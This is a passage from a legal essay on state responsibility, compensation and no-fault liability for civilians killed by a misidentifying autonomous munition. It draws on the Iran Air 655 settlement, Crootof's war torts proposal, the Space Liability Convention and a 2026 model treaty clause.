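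*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals from October. Seven countries from different regions called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, so both proposals assumed a binding result. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold counts as evidence of broad support for international controls on autonomous weapons.

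The conference ended a day late, on 21 November, with a compromise. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to these two countries.

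Both sides gave something up. The supporters of a treaty got a drafting task with a deadline rather than another round of discussion, and the United States accepted two years instead of five. But the experts will start from a text that no longer bans unanticipated effects, and a state that helped remove the ban in September can oppose restoring it. Governments could also spend the two years on the document's form and leave liability for malfunctions unchanged.

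Even a binding protocol in 2028 would be of limited use to people harmed before then, because it would apply only to states that accepted it and only to what they did after it took effect for them. A claim over a strike today has to rest on existing law.

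## What would victims receive, and would liability without fault help?

If a court found that the strike on the bus broke existing law, the state would owe full reparation under Article 31 of the ILC Articles for the injury the strike caused, including moral damage such as the families' grief. Without a breach, the state would owe the families nothing under the Articles. The families would depend on the state's generosity or on a separate rule of liability without fault, which would require the state to pay for harm without proof of wrongdoing or carelessness.

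### What a responsible state owes

Restitution (Article 35), which means restoring the earlier situation, is impossible for the 31 people who died. Compensation (Article 36) covers damage that a court can value in money, such as the bus, the funerals and the income the passengers' children have lost. Satisfaction (Article 37), such as an apology, covers injury that neither restitution nor compensation can repair. Article 34 allows a claimant to combine all three.

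Article 30 can require a guarantee against repetition, which might matter more to other bus passengers than any payment. The army might have to stop using the munition on bus routes until engineers had retrained the classifier on civilian vehicles under netting.

The amount of compensation depends on which rule the state broke. If the army should have set the munition to abandon its attack when the link failed, the deaths resulted from the breach and the state must compensate for them. If the state's only breach was refusing to investigate afterwards, it would owe something for that refusal but not for the deaths.

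Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also requires a party to pay compensation only if it has violated the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol, and then only "if the case demands".

Courts have struggled to value wartime harm. In *Armed Activities*, a case about Uganda's invasion of the eastern Congo, the ICJ found Uganda responsible in 2005 but did not set compensation until 2022, when it awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the Court normally requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrong and the injury. When there are too many injuries to prove individually, it may award a global sum within the range that the evidence allows. The Court did not explain how it reached the global sums it awarded against Uganda, and one judge described them as "snatched from thin air". Compensation for 31 named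 passengers should be easier to calculate.

The International Law Commission took up compensation as a topic in 2025, with the Latvian lawyer Mārtiņš Paparinskis as special rapporteur. Article 36 is very short, so guidance on valuing deaths and on global sums would be useful. Paparinskis argued in 2020 against "crippling" compensation, meaning awards large enough to ruin the state that has to pay them. The work is at an early stage. It concerns wrongful acts, so it is unlikely to help families who cannot prove a breach.

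### Who can claim, and where

The Articles and Article 91 operate mainly between states. The passengers' government would bring the claim, and the ICJ regards the victims as the intended beneficiaries of a payment, not as holders of the right to it. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation in the law of war "depersonalized" because the injured person is not the claimant. A government may drop a strong claim for the sake of a peace agreement. If the passengers were citizens of the state that launched the munition, no other government would normally claim for them. Abraham accepts that a direct right for individuals would keep politics out of the decision to claim, but still argues that only states should have the right.

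Article 33 does not affect rights that individuals have under other rules. For example, the European Court of Human Rights can award compensation directly to victims' relatives. But Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention in September 2022, so the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 cannot sue Russia in that court.

State immunity usually prevents victims from suing a foreign state in their own courts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing victims of German crimes in the Second World War to sue Germany in Italian courts, although Germany had admitted that the crimes were unlawful. The Court found that immunity covers what a state's armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict, however serious the violation.

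Immunity does not protect a state in its own courts, but victims often lose there for other reasons. In September 2009, a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. He believed the people around them were insurgents, but many were civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, holding that individuals had no direct claim under international law and that German law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad. In 2022, a district court in The Hague held that the Netherlands must compensate victims of a 2007 bombing in Chora, Afghanistan, because the state had not adequately shown why it considered their home a military target.

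A government can sue another government only in a court with jurisdiction, which depends on consent. In *War Torts*, an article on autonomous weapons, Rebecca Crootof (2016) counted only 72 of the 193 UN members as subject to the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Some treaties also give the Court jurisdiction, but those on international humanitarian law do not.

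States sometimes create a special body to decide compensation claims after a war, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did. In 2009 their claims commission awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $163 million, but neither government appears to have paid. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, objects that such bodies help only specific, politically popular groups of victims. Her example is the commission then proposed for Ukraine, which a group of states has since agreed by treaty to create. Nobody has proposed a similar body for people harmed by a faulty classifier.

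### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then a new system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles at them. According to Crootof, Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a different account, in which Aegis collected accurate data and the crew misread the situation.

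The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. It was hit only about seven minutes after it first appeared on radar. An operator saw an identification code that Iranian F-14s used, but the code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator's equipment was still set to the area around the airport. Several crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending, but Aegis recorded a steady climb to nearly 13,000 feet. Somebody called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's radio warnings.

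The investigators concluded that no member of the US Navy had been negligent. They also thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a battle. The case is a poor precedent for a classifier's error because people made the identification. It still helps in estimating what the bus passengers' families might receive, because the United States paid compensation for civilians it had mistaken for a military target while denying wrongdoing.

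Eight days after the shoot-down, President Reagan offered the families compensation *ex gratia*. The administration said in a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the offer was voluntary and did not rest on "any legal liability or obligation". It made a specific offer a year later. According to *Crash compo. offered*, a July 1989 newspaper report, the amounts were not negotiable, and the Iranian families would not be paid until the United States found a suitable intermediary.

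By then Iran had already sued. In its application of 17 May 1989, summarised in the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran relied on the Chicago and Montreal Conventions, the two aviation treaties now at issue over flight PS752. The United States objected to the Court's jurisdiction. The judges were due to hear those objections in September 1994, but both governments asked for a postponement to negotiate.

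Iran and the United States settled on 9 February 1996 for $131.8 million. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* allocated $61.8 million of this to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The other $70 million settled disputes unrelated to the airliner, mainly over Iranian assets and bank accounts, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996).

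Briscoe reported in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that the families would receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for each of the others. These payments would total $61.8 million if 164 victims were wage-earners and 84 were not. Iran's news agency said that $30 million of the settlement was for the lost aircraft, but American officials denied this.

The families had waited more than seven years for the agreement, in which the United States expressed "deep regret" but admitted no responsibility. Iran gave up all further claims over the incident, and both governments agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent. The Court closed the case without deciding whether it had jurisdiction or whether a mistaken shoot-down breaches either treaty.

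### Payment without responsibility

The Iran Air settlement was unusually large, but states often pay without accepting responsibility. According to a figure Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million to civilian victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Germany paid $5,000 for each victim of its 2009 air strike near Kunduz, also without admitting liability.

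In the State Department's *Background Briefing on Iranian Airbus Compensation to Victims* (1988), American officials said that international law requires a state to pay if its use of force was unlawful or grossly negligent, but not for injuries incidental to lawful force. A state may still choose to pay. The amount is then "totally discretionary", and the state can set a flat sum or consider each victim's age, earnings and dependants. Anyone who accepts the money must release the state from further liability.

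The official who gave the briefing said that the United States normally pays nothing for damage incidental to military operations. The airliner was different because the Navy had decided to shoot down that particular aircraft, which turned out not to be military. This distinction would favour the families of the bus passengers, since the munition attacked the bus itself rather than hitting it while attacking a tank. But the official presented the distinction as a reason for generosity, not as a legal rule.

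For a family that needs money soon, an *ex gratia* payment may be the best available result, because nobody has to prove why the classifier failed. But the family cannot demand the payment, challenge the amount or obtain a finding about what happened. The payment also does not oblige the army to retrain the classifier or warn other commanders about netting. Payment can be slow even when nobody disputes it. Iraq agreed from the outset to pay for its attack on the American frigate *Stark* in May 1987, but the State Department was still working on the death claims more than a year later.

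### Crootof's war torts

Crootof wants to replace this discretion with a legal duty. In 2016 she proposed that states be strictly liable for "war torts" committed by their autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime, and she defined war torts as serious violations of IHL that make a state responsible. The state would pay because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and because it can afford to.

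She gives three main reasons for strict liability. Carelessness is very hard to prove when many people design, test and use a weapon. Autonomous weapons are also inherently dangerous, and national laws often impose strict liability for dangerous activities even when they are lawful. Finally, a state that only has to take reasonable care can keep launching weapons as long as it takes that care each time. If it must pay for every accident, it also has a reason to launch fewer.

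Crootof would allow a defence if the state proves that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. She suggests a treaty could create a special tribunal where independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" would bring claims for victims, so families would not have to depend on their government or pay for the case themselves.

Strict liability under the 2016 proposal would remove the need to prove carelessness, but a war tort would still require a violation of IHL, which is a weakness in the bus case. If a reasonable mistake means that the army did not breach the rule of distinction, there may be no violation. If every strike on civilians is a breach, existing law already requires reparation, and Crootof's tribunal would make that duty easier to enforce.

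Crootof's later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), removes this obstacle. Its proposal is no longer limited to autonomous weapons, and states would have to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The families would not need to show that the army broke any rule. According to Abraham, however, she leaves open whether liability should be strict or depend on reasonable care, and a reasonable-care standard could defeat the families' claim again. He reports that she also considers combining two systems, one for claims based on fault and an administrative one that does not require fault. The administrative system would suit the first strike on the bus, and the fault-based system would suit a repeated strike that the army should have prevented.

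### Satellites and hazardous activities

States have accepted liability without fault before. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but for damage in space the claimant must prove fault. The launching state can avoid absolute liability to the extent that it proves the claimant state, or people it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It cannot use this defence if its own activities were unlawful.

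The best-known claim concerned *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody died, but the search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million of this, relying on the Convention and general principles of international law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability.

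Even with a clear rule and an identified satellite, Canada recovered only half of what it claimed. Under the Convention, either side can request a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Only states can bring claims, and the Convention excludes the launching state's own nationals. A treaty that copied it for autonomous weapons would help foreign victims establish liability, but would not give the families of the bus passengers a claim of their own.

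In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted non-binding principles on allocating loss when hazardous activities harm people or the environment across a border. Under these principles, each state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, and should make the operator of the activity liable without proof of fault. The operator should carry insurance or other financial security, and if that is not enough, the state should ensure that additional money is available.

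Guaranteed funds are useful because victims need payment as well as a judgment. Apart from that, the principles are of little use to the families, because they apply only to damage that crosses a border, and their drafters had in mind activities such as running chemical plants and transporting oil, not attacking an enemy.

### Liability without fault in the bus example

Under a rule that covered all civilian harm from autonomous weapons, the families would have to prove that the state launched the munition, that it killed the passengers, that the passengers were civilians, and the extent of their own losses. A serial number in the wreckage might be enough to prove that the state launched it. The families would not need the training images, the test results or an explanation of the score of 0.94, so the army could keep its classifier secret without weakening their claim.

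At the rates the United States paid in 1996, the total for 31 deaths would be between $4.65 million and $9.3 million, depending on how many passengers were wage-earners, which an army could afford. Each family bears its loss alone, but the state can spread the cost among all its taxpayers, whom it was presumably defending when it launched the munition. This is the best argument for liability without fault, and it applies even if nobody was careless.

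The rule would also encourage states to look for unknown defects. Under a standard of reasonable care, engineers can stop once they have run the tests a court would expect. If the state must also pay for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, it has a financial reason to keep testing and to limit each search for targets.

This incentive may be weak. At $300,000 per death and the earlier estimate of 0.04 expected deaths per launch, each launch would add $12,000 to the state's expected bill, while an armoured vehicle can cost millions. Abraham reports that Crootof herself doubts that liability would directly make states more careful, and that she expects more from indirect effects, including better information about civilian harm. If families filed claims over three netted buses in a month, the pattern would be visible even if the army had never investigated.

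For the second bus, liability without fault would bring quicker payment but could hide the more serious wrong, that the army had ignored the first strike. Payment alone would not require the army to admit this or to guarantee that it would not do so again. The families should therefore be able to accept the money and still claim that the state broke the law, the opposite of the release that the United States required.

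### Objections and replies

Civilians also die in lawful attacks, and their families usually receive nothing. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the existing balance of interests in the law of war. Abraham contrasts national laws, which impose strict liability where people may not injure each other, with the law of war, which permits some injuries to civilians. If states had to pay for all of those injuries, he argues, the same death would be both permissible collateral damage and a wrong that required reparation.

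This contradiction disappears if the payment is not reparation for a wrong. Launching a satellite is lawful, but the launching state must still pay if the satellite falls on a house. Abraham would probably answer that war is too different from spaceflight for the comparison to work. But his book *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) criticises states' "near blanket immunity" and argues that civilians should be able to use tort law.

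A rule limited to autonomous weapons is harder to justify. If a gunner had made the same reasonable mistake about the bus, the families would have suffered the same loss. An army might also choose human gunners to avoid paying compensation, even if they made more mistakes than the munition. In 2016 Crootof argued that the limit was justified because autonomous weapons are both unpredictable and designed to kill. Those are good reasons to start with autonomous weapons, but they do not justify giving victims of other weapons less. A fairer rule would cover every civilian whom an army attacks after mistaking them for a military target, whatever the weapon. This would follow the distinction the State Department drew in 1988, and would cost less than paying for all collateral damage.

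States may refuse to accept liability without fault. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, and that few have entered into force. The Space Liability Convention was easier to accept because few states launched satellites and accidents were rare. Armies that expect to launch thousands of autonomous weapons have more to lose. Crootof replies that without a no-fault rule, public anger after a disaster would lead courts to stretch criminal law instead. She adds that states already pay voluntarily, and that they might accept a duty to pay if it clearly did not imply guilt. The Iran Air case gives this some support, because the United States was willing to pay millions but not to admit fault. But a government that values its freedom to choose when and how much to pay has little reason to give it up.

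A rich state might treat compensation as the price of a licence to kill civilians, which is a serious worry because the expected cost per launch is low. A treaty could reduce this danger by stating that payment never makes an attack lawful and does not prevent prosecution. It could also require the state to investigate every strike it pays for. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who deliberately attacked a bus would still face trial.

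The enemy could also exploit the rule by inventing victims or by hanging netting on civilian buses to provoke strikes that are expensive for the other side. Crootof's defence for unreasonable risks would not cover the netting tactic, because the passengers may know nothing about it. Bus drivers who use netting to protect themselves from drones should not lose compensation either. A better solution would be for the state that launched the strike to pay the families in full, then recover the money from the enemy state if it can prove the deception. It would rarely succeed while the war continued, but the loss would fall on the two governments rather than the families. Independently verifying deaths and paying relatives directly would limit fraud.

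### A model clause from 2026

The wording of a liability rule can exclude the cases where victims need it most. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty clause for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. A state would be responsible for harm from the system's autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person took part in the targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that people had enough control over the system when it was deployed and that the harm resulted from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters".

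Nayak and colleagues score control from 0 to 1. The ability to stop the system counts for 30%, and the rest depends on how well people can understand the system, predict it and audit it afterwards, and on how much time they have to intervene. The required score rises with the likelihood that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 if the most civilian-looking target has an 85% chance of being civilian, and 0.98 if the targets are wholly civilian. These weights and thresholds are illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

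If a treaty extended the clause to physical weapons, the munition in the bus example would probably fail the first test. It would get half marks for the ability to stop it, because this depended on a link that could fail. Even with full marks for everything else, it would score 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the army could not use the exception if the required score was 0.875.

A state with a better-controlled weapon might be able to use the exception. Suppose such a weapon passed the first test and still destroyed the bus. The army would argue that it had programmed the weapon to attack armoured vehicles, so an attack on a bus was outside the weapon's parameters. The families would reply that the weapon had attacked an object whose score passed the threshold, within the permitted area and time, as its program required. If the army's reading prevailed, the exception would free the state from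 liability when it had taken good care and the failure was unforeseen, which is the case liability without fault is supposed to cover.

The opening words of the clause could have the same effect without any test of control. If the commander authorised attacks only on armoured vehicles, the army could argue that the strike on the bus fell outside the "deployment authorisation", so the clause did not apply. To protect the families, the drafters would have to define both sets of parameters by where and when the weapon may operate, and state that hitting the wrong kind of target does not take a strike outside them.
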